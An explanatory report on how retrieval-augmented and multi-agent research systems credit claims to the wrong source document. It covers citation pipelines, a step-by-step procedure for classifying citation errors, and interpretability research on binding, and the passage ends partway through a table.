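# How AI systems credit claims to the wrong source when they combine documents

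## How AI systems write from several documents

Many AI systems answer a question by fetching several documents and combining them into one text, with references to show where each statement came from. Cross-source misattribution occurs when the system credits one of these documents with a claim that comes from another.

In a hypothetical example, two trials of the same treatment report its effect on the same scale, where zero means no benefit. Trial A has 1,000 participants and an effect of 0.10. Trial B has 100 participants and an effect of 0.60. An AI system summarising both reports credits 0.60 to trial A and 0.10 to trial B. The numbers and references are all real, but both statements are false. A reader would believe that the large trial found a strong benefit, and anyone who used the summary to average the trials by size would get the wrong result. Checking for made-up numbers or dead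 links would not catch the error.

### From documents to passages

AI systems that combine documents are built around a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text that comes before it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, called the prompt, before the model writes its answer.

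A small collection of documents can go into the prompt whole. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the limit at 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. For anything bigger, the software has to search, and it usually searches passages, called "chunks", instead of whole documents. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives two reasons for splitting documents up. First, search software represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single embedding of a long report on many themes loses the finer details. Second, only a fraction of a long document usually bears on the question, so giving the model full-length documents is a poor choice even now that models accept very long inputs.

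Anthropic describes the search roughly as follows. The software cuts every document into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens and stores an embedding for each. It then looks for the chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. An older method also searches for exact words, which helps with terms such as error codes that embeddings tend not to distinguish well. The software merges the two lists, and another model may then re-rank the candidates. In Anthropic's own tests, the model re-ranked about 150 candidates, and the top 20 chunks went into the prompt. In the invented example, a question about the treatment would probably retrieve one results passage from each trial, and the two would look much alike because trial reports describe their results in similar phrases.

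*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that cutting a document into chunks removes context a reader needs to interpret a passage correctly. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence from a company filing which reports that "the company's revenue" grew by 3% over the previous quarter. On its own, the sentence doesn't identify the company or the quarter. Similarly, the sentence in a trial report that contains the 0.60 may be many pages from the trial's name, and once the software has cut the report into chunks, only a label connects the two.

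### Labels and citation markers

Attaching that label is routine for ordinary software. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a deployed system that searches a company's help articles. Each chunk gets an identifier made up of the article's number and the chunk's position in it, such as "KB123456::chunk=0". Software copies this identifier exactly through the search, the merging of lists and the re-ranking. A language model then writes new sentences, and it may not preserve the link between a passage and its document.

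The prompt that combines passages with their labels can be very simple. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) print one that tells the model to use the document if it is relevant and to cite it with a bracketed 1. Below the instructions, the prompt has a line labelled "Document 1", which gives Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and a question asking for that capital. A prompt for the two trials would have a Document 1 and a Document 2.

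The model's answer then contains claims, which are statements that can be true or false. Each claim may have a citation marker, such as [2], that points to the source, which is the document the answer credits with the claim.

A model generates a citation marker in the same way as any other text, one token after another. At the end of a claim, the next token might be a full stop or an opening bracket, and after the bracket it might be a 1 or a 2. Van Dort and Heuss studied the choice between the full stop and the bracket in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and compared the model's scores for the two tokens. They then found the internal components that pushed towards the bracket. When they amplified those components by a factor of 1.2, more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left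 out appeared, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. So in this model, it is possible to switch the marker on without changing the claim. The experiment tested only one small model on short factual questions, and larger models may well work differently inside. But wherever a model writes its own markers, no separate step checks the digit against the document it refers to unless a developer adds one.

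Developers do add such steps, and they vary in strictness. OpenAI's *citation formatting*, a guide for programmers, describes a light version. The programmer gives every source an ID and instructs the model to write that ID between special markers, which a program later turns into links. The guide also recommends telling the model never to invent source IDs. A model can disobey that instruction, but a program can also discard any ID that is not on the list. Programmers can choose whether an ID stands for a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. Line ranges are the most exact but the hardest for the model to get right, so OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems. It also advises against unfamiliar marker formats, which lead to more citation errors.

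Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, describes a tighter link between an answer and its sources. The software splits each document into sentences, and the model outputs its citations in a fixed format, which a program converts into a document number, a location and the quoted passage. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation contains a valid pointer to one of the supplied documents. Google's Grounding with Google Search feature instead returns the answer with a separate record that links each stretch of text, identified by the positions of its first and last characters, to one or more numbered web pages. The programmer's code then inserts the bracketed numbers.

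All of this rules out links that point to nothing, but not the swap in the invented example, because trial A's report is a real document that the user supplied, and a link from 0.60 to that report is valid. The mistake is easier to catch if the software shows the quoted passage, because the reader would see a sentence from trial A's report with 0.10 in it next to the claim that trial A found 0.60. An enforced link also doesn't ensure that a claim has a citation. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for each value extracted from a document, so it tells programmers who use the feature for this purpose to check that each value has at least one.

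Some systems write an answer without references and then search for documents to attach to it, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. According to *DeepSurvey* (2026), programs that write literature surveys typically work in a similar way. A citation added this way identifies a document that appeared to match the finished sentence, which may not be the document the sentence came from. The matching step could, for example, confuse two trials of the same treatment.

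### What a deep research system adds

So far there has been one search and one answer. A deep research system runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *SurveyWeave* (2026) defines the agents in these systems by what they do repeatedly, which is to plan searches, read sources and write up what they find, and it names OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity Deep Research as commercial examples. (An agent, here, is a language model that uses tools such as web search in a loop.)

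*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the loop formally. The system keeps a store of its current plan, the evidence so far and its own working notes. At each step it plans, searches, reads, analyses or synthesises, and adds the result to the store. Searching and reading add text from outside, while the other three actions add text the model wrote. The final report draws on both. In simple retrieval-augmented generation, the model usually writes its answer directly from the retrieved passages, so its own paraphrases don't accumulate between the source and the answer.

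Several agents usually share the work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three leading open-source systems and found the same basic roles in each. A searcher condenses the pages that a search returns, a researcher writes notes with citations from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The paper compares this arrangement to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can change at every handover. Commercial systems follow the same general plan. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of its research feature, in which one agent plans the work and creates others that search in parallel and condense what they find for the lead agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* also describes a last stage, in which a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report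 and finds where the citations belong.

Source labels can go wrong whenever one agent passes its notes to another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems, each researcher's note has its own numbered list of references. Source 2 in one note and source 2 in another can be different documents, and Hirsch and colleagues had to warn their human annotators not to confuse them. The orchestrator also has to keep them distinct when it merges the lists. In MS-Agent, the agents cite one another's notes by an internal code, and a later agent has to convert each code back into a web address. Some final reports still contained the codes, which are meaningless to readers. When TrajectoryKit, the third system, publishes a report, it uses the report's own source list to replace the bracketed numbers with links, so if the orchestrator has written the wrong number, the link works but leads to the wrong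 page.

Hirsch and colleagues also report real cases that resemble the invented one. In one, a researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release for the whole sentence. The press release supports the $1 billion figure but doesn't include the percentage. The percentage came from a LinkedIn post and a different PwC article, which the agent had in its input but didn't cite.

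### What a reader needs to know about a cited claim

Three questions cover it. Does the source exist? Does it say this? Did the claim come from it?

Whether the source exists is now the easiest question to settle. A program can compare each citation marker with the list of documents that the system fetched and delete any that match nothing. Hirsch and colleagues removed invented web addresses this way before they measured anything else. Both sources in the two-trial summary pass this check.

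Checking whether a source supports a claim requires an entailment test, a judgment of whether a passage is enough to establish the claim. A person can do this by reading the source, but at scale researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the claim and the source and returns a verdict. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini with a prompt that offers three grades (full, partial or no support). Full support requires only that "most information" in the statement comes from the documents, so a long sentence with one misplaced number might still be graded as full support. They also compared their complete procedure, which uses this test several times, with human labels on 50 sentences, and the two agreed on 76%. That figure covers several kinds of citation error as well as sentences with no error, so it doesn't measure how well a judge detects a claim with the wrong source.

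The judge's verdict can depend heavily on which text it receives. If it gets only trial A's report, it should reject the claim that trial A found 0.60. If it gets both reports at once, 0.60 appears in the text, and a careless judge could accept the claim.

The hardest question to answer is whether the claim came from the source, since a source can support a claim without having produced it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training data and then attached a document that agreed. The printed sentence would be the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the system fetched the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had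 a causal influence on the statement. A real paper that the system never fetched would fail the first condition.

Readers can't tell from the finished text where a claim came from. To find out, someone has to examine the model's internals, as van Dort and Heuss did, or keep a log of what each agent received and wrote, as Hirsch and colleagues did. For the two trials, an editor could see from such a log that only trial B's report in the prompt contained 0.60, and would know to credit the number to trial B.

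## Telling a wrong-source claim from other citation errors

Most people who check an AI-written text have the text, its references and sometimes the source documents, but no log of how the system produced it. That is enough to classify most citation errors, and the type of error determines the repair. If a true claim cites the wrong source, an editor can change the citation, but the editor has to delete a claim that no document supports.

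Checkers usually check claim–citation pairs, each consisting of one claim and one source cited for it, so a claim with two citation markers gives two pairs. They also have to decide which documents belong to the set. Here, the set is every document the system received from the user or fetched itself, including those the final text doesn't cite.

### A procedure for sorting errors

The first step is to split the sentence into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a person can separately check as true or false. The second is to separate each finding from the study or person the sentence names as its source. "Trial A found an effect of 0.60 [2]" has a finding (an effect of 0.60), a named source (trial A) and a marker (which points to source 2). In the examples below, source 1 is the report of trial A, the large trial that found 0.10, and source 2 is the report of trial B, the small one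 that found 0.60.

Steps 1 to 3 apply to each atomic claim, and steps 4 and 5 to the whole sentence.

1. Look for a citation. If a claim needs one and has none, the error is a missing citation. Example: "The larger trial found an effect of 0.10."
2. Check that the cited work exists. If it doesn't, the error is a fabricated reference. Example: "Another trial found an effect of 0.30 [3]", where source 3 is a report that nobody wrote.
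3. Compare the finding with the cited document. If the document doesn't support it, search the rest of the set. If another document does, the error is a wrong-source citation. Example: "One trial found an effect of 0.60 [1]." If no document does, it is an unsupported claim. Example: "The benefit lasted five years [2]", when neither trial followed its patients for that long.
4. Compare any study, author or speaker named in the sentence with the real origin of the finding. If they differ, the error is wrong-source wording. Example: "Trial A found an effect of 0.60 [2]."
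5. Read the sentence again as a whole. If it joins details from several documents into something that the documents don't establish even together, it is a blended claim. Example: "A trial with 1,000 participants found an effect of 0.60 [1][2]."

A sentence can fail more than one step. In "Trial A found an effect of 0.60 [1]", both the name and the marker are wrong. If an editor changes only the marker to [2], the citation will link to the right report, but the sentence will still name the wrong trial.

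The search through the other documents in step 3 takes the most work, and many studies leave it out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an LLM judge graded 5,140 citations of legal norms from 15 models. It graded 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real norms that don't support the claim and 1.6% as norms that don't exist. The 45.2% includes more than wrong-source errors, because the grades don't show whether another norm supports the claim. The model had the law right but cited the wrong provision if another norm does support the claim, and may have had the law wrong if none does. Step 2 alone would catch few of the bad citations, since only about one in thirty pointed to a norm that doesn't exist.

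Step 2 can be hard to apply because a reference can be partly real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a hand-coded sample of 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. Of these, 66 were total fabrications and 27 had partly corrupted details. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes references in which every field looks plausible but the combination matches no publication, such as an author list made up of real-sounding surnames from the field. A workable rule is that if the details still identify one real work, the checker can note the faulty ones and go on to step 3. A working link doesn't prove that the cited work exists. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, report that one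 tool listed a nonexistent article with an identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper.

A citation to the wrong page of the right document sends the reader to the wrong place but still credits the right source. In legal research, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) classes this error separately from non-existent cases, misquotations and cases that don't support the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) plants errors in legal documents to test whether models detect them. One kind of error changes only the page. Another replaces the cited case with one that the same document cites elsewhere. This is close to a wrong-source citation because the substitute is real and probably concerns a related matter.

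### Sentences that need several sources

Step 5 shouldn't flag valid comparisons. "The larger trial found the smaller effect [1][2]" appears in neither report, but anyone with both reports can confirm it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing evaluation methods on sentences with two clauses and two sources. The cited documents should jointly support both clauses, and each citation should contribute to that support. The comparison of the trials passes, but the claim about a trial with 1,000 participants and an effect of 0.60 fails because the two reports together contradict it.

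A single citation covering several claims can hide a wrong-source error. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example from a set of articles about a drug recall. A model wrote that regulators had issued a recall, that the impurity was linked to an outside solvent supplier and that patients should consult their doctors. It cited one passage for all three claims, but the advice to patients came from another article in the set. A checker who judges the summary as a whole would find it partly supported, while splitting it into atomic claims shows that only the advice cites the wrong source.

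### True details in a false whole

Splitting sentences up has a drawback, however, which researchers first examined closely in biographies. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages and asked for short biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One model, Llama-2-13b-chat, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer of that name was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970.

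FActScore, the standard measure at the time, gave this biography 100%. It splits a text into atomic claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the fraction that Wikipedia supports. Both dates in the biography count as supported, because one Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and another died in 1970. Readers wrongly infer that these were the same man because both dates appear in one biography, but that inference is not among the atomic claims FActScore checks.

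Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all the group's claims against that page alone. The two Hanley dates now score 1/2, whichever man's page is used. In a longer example, the score of a biography that merged three men called John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%.

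They collected 500 ambiguous names and left titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" in the prompt, so the models had the means to keep people apart. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see, per answer | Real people described, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
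| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT mostly wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the old measure but lower on the new one, apparently because it was good at copying sentences from the passages but bad at noticing whom they were about. The gap between the two scores reflects merged identities, which are one kind of blended claim, and doesn't measure any other wrong-source errors. The test also used names chosen to cause trouble. The models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

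The flaw in the checking method doesn't depend on the model. It also affects citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. "Dick Hanley was born in 1936 [1]. He died in 1970 [2]" would get full marks if each marker led to a page with that date, even if the pages described different men. Chiang and Lee didn't observe false biographies with near-perfect citation recall, because the models' recall was only 55% to 73%, but the problem would show up if models cited better. It can also occur without a shared name. They point out that Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and that Tokyo has about 14 million people, but joining the two facts with "because" produces nonsense. A checker therefore has to test not only each fact but also whether the facts concern the same person, trial or year, and whether one thing caused the other.

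Merged identities have since caused harm outside experiments. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), a Google search summary combined the biography of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian musician, with that of another man with the same last name, and falsely described the musician as a sex offender. A First Nation that had been arranging a concert with him cancelled it and later apologised. Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the suit in July.

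In June 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries, The Decoder (2026) reported. Search Engine Land adds that the court found the summary had conflated information about other companies with information about the publishers, and that the disputed claims did not appear on the linked sites. Google said it would appeal, Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW. Someone who checked only the linked sites would have classed these as unsupported claims, because recognising the conflation also requires seeing the pages about the other companies.

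### Which errors scientists notice

Both cases came to light because the people and companies concerned knew the truth about themselves. Scientists can likewise spot errors when an AI system describes their own papers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors found this way. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the system's answers. The team, which included a third scientist and a model developer, sorted the problems into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Only 11 of the 68 questions drew on more than one paper.

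Three of the patterns concern confusion about sources, and their names are easy to mix up:

- Document linking failure means that the system can't reliably connect a result or method to the right paper. The answer treats the papers as one pool of evidence, and a reader can't tell which paper supports what.
- Source confusion means that the answer credits one paper with another's content, for instance by attaching a technique from one paper to an experiment in a different one.
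- Reference confusion means that the answer cites the wrong thing for specific content. In one answer about three papers, the system consistently matched the papers' years with the wrong content. A scientist said it seemed to be "struggling to correctly keep track of which citation is which".

In this report's terms, reference confusion is mostly wrong-source citation, though it also includes mentioning the wrong table within one paper. Source confusion includes wrong-source wording and many blended claims. Document linking failure has no exact counterpart because it describes a whole answer rather than a single claim. The procedure would probably record it as a series of missing citations.

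Ten more scientists, all recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the schema. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions, three about each paper and three about all of them together. They reacted aloud as they first read the answers and pointed out whatever seemed wrong. They then went through a checklist based on the schema.

| Error | Scientists who noticed it unprompted | Further scientists who noticed it with the checklist |
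|---|---|---|
| Reference confusion | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Source confusion | 3 of 10 | 2 |
| Document linking failure | 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Invented citation details (authors, dates, titles and so on) | 1 of 10 | 8 |

The checklist column seems to count only new discoveries, since all ten scientists noticed misinterpretations of their papers before using the checklist and the table gives zero for that error afterwards. The jump from one to eight is the most striking result, though the paper's text names only five scientists who found invented details with the checklist. Either way, only one of the ten set out to check the references when reading about their own work.

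The checklist helped less with confusion between sources, which may be partly due to its wording. One question directly addresses whether the answer attributes information to the correct paper. But the question on reference confusion uses a mix-up between two tables as its example, which could steer a reader away from mix-ups between papers. The checklist has no separate question for document linking failure.

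These counts aren't error rates, because nobody established how many answers contained each error. We therefore can't tell how many errors the scientists missed. Each scientist also had only three multi-paper answers in which papers could easily be confused, which makes five reports of source confusion look fairly high. The checklist always came second, so the scientists may have found some of the extra errors just because they looked again.

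The choice of model also limits the results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that they could run on their own machines, with room for about 60 retrieved sentences per question. Each sentence was labeled with its paper's title, section and an ID, but the model still confused papers. The labels apparently left out authors, dates and journals, which may be why the model invented those details. A stronger model with whole papers in its prompt could make far fewer errors of both kinds. The schema is a useful list of errors to look for, but the numbers don't show how often current systems make them.

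### Hard cases

When two documents support a claim and the text cites only one, the citation is correct, but it isn't faithful if the model took the claim from the other document. When the text cites one document that supports the claim and another that doesn't, the second citation is a wrong-source citation by definition, although the reader still has a good source. A count of wrong-source citations will therefore be higher than a count of claims that no cited document supports.

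Reviews raise a different difficulty because they repeat other people's findings. If a review reports that trial B found an effect of 0.60, citing the review for that statement is acceptable, though trial B's own report would be better. Writing "The review found an effect of 0.60" credits the wrong source, and a reader could then count the review and trial B as two independent results. A repeated finding can also be wrong. In the weather literature that Al Kalbani and colleagues studied, several articles describe a current of air called the Spanish plume as moist, although the original 1968 definition describes it as dry. One AI-written synthesis repeated the mistake. A citation to one of those later articles would pass step 3 even though the claim is wrong.

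A paper may also state a view in order to reject it. For example, Smith might write, "Some researchers hold that the treatment works only in young patients", and then spend a page arguing against them. "Smith holds that the treatment works only in young patients" is wrong-source wording, because it names the wrong speaker. If the text states the claim without naming Smith but cites Smith's paper, the checker has to return to step 3. The error is a wrong-source citation if another document in the set argues for that view, and an unsupported claim otherwise. Searching Smith's paper for matching words would miss the error, so the entailment test needs enough surrounding text to show who is speaking and whether Smith agrees.

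The drug recall shows a milder version. In the article the model cited, the company blamed an outside supplier. The model's summary links the contamination to the supplier without saying that this was the company's claim. Another article in the set reports that investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. The cited article shows only that the company blamed the supplier, so a strict checker would reject the citation unless the summary included the words "the company said".

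A referee's comment on a manuscript is a separate document with a different author, even if a journal publishes it beside the paper. Crediting the comment to the paper, as one tool did in Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, is therefore a misattribution. If the set of documents includes the comment, the checker will find the sentence there and record a wrong-source citation, plus wrong-source wording if the text names the paper's authors. If the set has only the paper, the checker won't find the sentence and will record the same mistake as an unsupported claim.

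## Why a model loses track of which source said what

To credit a claim to the right source, a model has to keep track of which document each finding came from. Researchers call the general task of keeping related pieces of information together binding, and they mostly study it with prompts much simpler than sets of documents, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model that answers "Pete" makes a binding error, because it pairs a name and a food that are both in the prompt but don't belong together. A model summarizing trials makes the same kind of error when it credits trial B's effect of 0.60 to trial A.

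Linking each claim to its source gets harder when the prompt contains many similar items. Given twenty trials of one treatment, for example, a model would have to match each of twenty effects to the right trial.

### How a model matches two things it has read

For each token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens, but only from earlier ones to later ones.

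Researchers use activation patching to find out what particular activations do. They run the model on two prompts that differ in a known way, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. If the answer changes from "tea" to "jam", the copied activations carried information that the answer depends on.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this technique to separate three ways in which a model might find the right item. In their main example, one prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the activations at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied them into the first. Each mechanism predicts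 a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied activations would carry | Answer to the first prompt after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the pair in the list (second) | Jam |
| Lexical | The word in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word itself (pie) | Pie |

A model needs the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it stores a pointer back to "Tim" in the activations for "tea" as it reads the sentence, then retrieves that pointer to answer the question.

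Earlier studies, many of them limited to two or three pairs, had concluded that models rely on position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 3 to 20 groups on open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20, position still largely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of a small Gemma model. The positional signal was imprecise there, and many answers came from groups near the one it indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals remained precise and compensated for much of this imprecision.

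A simple formula reproduces the pattern. The score of the candidate answer in group *i* is

score(*i*) = *a* × bell(*i*, *p*) + *b* × (1 if *i* = *q*, otherwise 0) + *c* × (1 if *i* = *r*, otherwise 0)

where *p*, *q* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The bell curve peaks at *p* and is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The weights *b* and *c* also vary with position. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, this formula matched the Gemma model's output probabilities at about 0.95. The earlier view, that the model simply picks the group at position *p*, reached only 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50). Keeping the bell curve but dropping the lexical and reflexive terms gave 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which word in the group was the answer.

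These experiments deliberately make the signals disagree. In an ordinary prompt they all point to the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the right answer. An imprecise position signal is therefore a risk mainly when the other signals are weak or ambiguous. Long prompts seem to make this more likely. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position carried almost no information about groups in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

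Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test documents or findings, so applying their results to citations is an inference. To write a citation marker after a finding, a model usually has to go back from the finding to a label that came before it. This resembles answering "Who loves tea?", where the reflexive mechanism matters most. But every name and food in a list was unique, so a word could pick out only one group. In a set of trial reports, every report names the treatment, and several may contain the same number. If models handle documents as they handle lists, a word match would leave several candidates, and the model would have to use position to choose between them.

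### When several passages match

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested a case with more than one match. The prompt contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" somewhere in a longer text, and the model has to complete a sentence with the river's code. Liu varied the content and length of the surrounding text and tested five open models with at most 3 billion parameters.

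Accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt included a sentence that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, it was 97–100% without such a sentence and 25–52% with at least one, depending on the model. Sentences that gave codes for other things made little difference in these prompts. Neutral text had almost no effect on most of the models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of it.

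A model may lose track of a source because similar passages compete for its attention. Each token divides its attention among earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. A passage with match score *s* gets a share equal to *e* to the power *s*, divided by the sum of the same expression over everything the token can attend to. A thousand poor matches add little to that sum, but a few near-perfect ones can take most of the attention. Liu found that the right sentence's share fell from 51–77% with no other text to 17–31% with competing sentences. This share explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while prompt length explained 2–8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly to test its effect, so these figures don't prove that the lost attention caused the errors.

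Some of the errors in Liu's experiment were unavoidable because nothing in the prompt indicated which of the river's codes was right. In the example of the two trials, the labels make clear that 0.60 is trial B's result. The experiment therefore shows how strongly rival values compete, but not how well models use a label to choose between them.

Models also make mistakes when each label has only one value. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight nouns, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the correct pairing from the model's activations. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the eight. (The average covers 14 models,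 since the other two made too few mistakes to measure.)

In a separate test with six pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the activations towards whatever the probe had read. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, but also made some correct answers wrong. So at least some binding errors happen even though the activations contain the correct pairing. If the same is true of documents, a misattributed finding doesn't show that the model failed to take in the source.

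### What triggers a citation marker

In the experiments so far, models had to give a name, a code or a task. Van Dort and Heuss applied activation patching to citation itself, in their experiment on whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct opens a bracket or ends the sentence. They scored each patch by how much of the difference between the runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document it restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

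A name that appears in both the document and the question has a major influence on whether the model cites the document. In the Kampala example, that name is "Uganda". The first layer adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches the activations for "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations at that one word in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Those activations seem to encode that the word already appeared in the document.

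Many components in later layers then contribute. Corrupting a single attention head, one of the units that carry out attention, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. But no head could produce a citation by itself, and a typical helpful patch restored only 10–30% of the difference. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that several conditions must hold at once, which makes citations easy to disrupt and hard to induce.

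If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activations at the answer ("Kampala") should be among the strongest influences on the citation, but they weren't. A citation can therefore depend largely on whether the document and the question mention the same thing. However, signals do gather at the answer in the late layers, so the answer still has some relevance. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't rule out that this process overlaps with how it chooses a citation.

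The bigger limitation for cross-source misattribution is that the main experiment used only one document, so the model decided whether to cite it but never had to choose between documents. Name matching would be a poor way to choose between two trials of the same treatment, but the experiment didn't test this.

Van Dort and Heuss tested the same components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from more than one document. Without intervention, the model cited all the required documents and no others in 0.1% of 6,808 cases. Amplifying the components by a factor of 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. These figures don't measure how often the model cited the wrong source, because an answer also fails if it has no citation, omits one of the documents or writes "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. The components were chosen for their effect on the opening bracket, so much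 of the improvement may come from citations the model would otherwise have omitted.

### Planted phrases and the 57% figure

In an older experiment, Wallat and colleagues did give a model several documents to choose from. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained for retrieval-augmented generation, on real users' questions, each with five retrieved passages. This experiment is the source of the often-quoted figure that "up to 57%" of citations are unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't really use the document it cited.

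They took a cited phrase from each answer, usually only two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they asked the question again. The phrase on its own shouldn't count as evidence. If an answer about penguins cites a passage that merely ends with the words "Emperor penguin", the model has probably matched words instead of using the passage. The share of planted passages that the model cited for the phrase depended on the type of passage:

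- 12% when the passage was a random one
- 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it
- 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else

The 57% therefore applies to passages the researchers had altered, not to the citations Command R+ makes in normal use. Wallat and colleagues could judge a case only when the new answer repeated the original phrase, which happened 63–70% of the time. They acknowledge that adding text might change how the model arrives at its answer, and that testing a single model provides limited evidence. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the claim reasonably well once the phrase was added.

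Passages with a matching phrase were cited far more often when they were also on the right topic (57% versus 12%). Passages from two trials of the same treatment would usually meet both conditions, which may help explain why a model cites the wrong one.

Asking a model afterwards where its answer came from may not help much. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested whether a model rereads its document when it reports whether an answer came from that document or from its own knowledge. Replacing or removing the document after the model had answered didn't change the report, which followed activations stored while the model was answering. The experiment didn't test how a model chooses between two documents, but it's a reason not to assume that a model rechecks its sources when it reports them.

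### Signs of a bad citation inside the model

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to real use. They had two small Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, with one citation per cited sentence, and compared the models' activations for good and bad citations.

A larger Llama model judged that the cited document didn't support the sentence for 93 of 301 citations (31%) from the model with 3 billion parameters, and for 107 of 572 (19%) from the model with 8 billion. The paper introduces the problem with a wrong-source example, in which a model correctly gives a dose as 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. However, the counts also include sentences that none of the documents supports, and there is no separate count for each kind of error. The judge also made mistakes, and its agreement with human assessors on 100 citations was substantial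 but not perfect (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Each layer of a model updates a token's activations in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier text. A feed-forward network then makes a second update, which researchers often interpret as knowledge from training. Dassen and colleagues calculated four scores from these steps at the moment when the model writes the source number:

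| Score | How to calculate it | Correct citations compared with bad ones |
|---|---|---|
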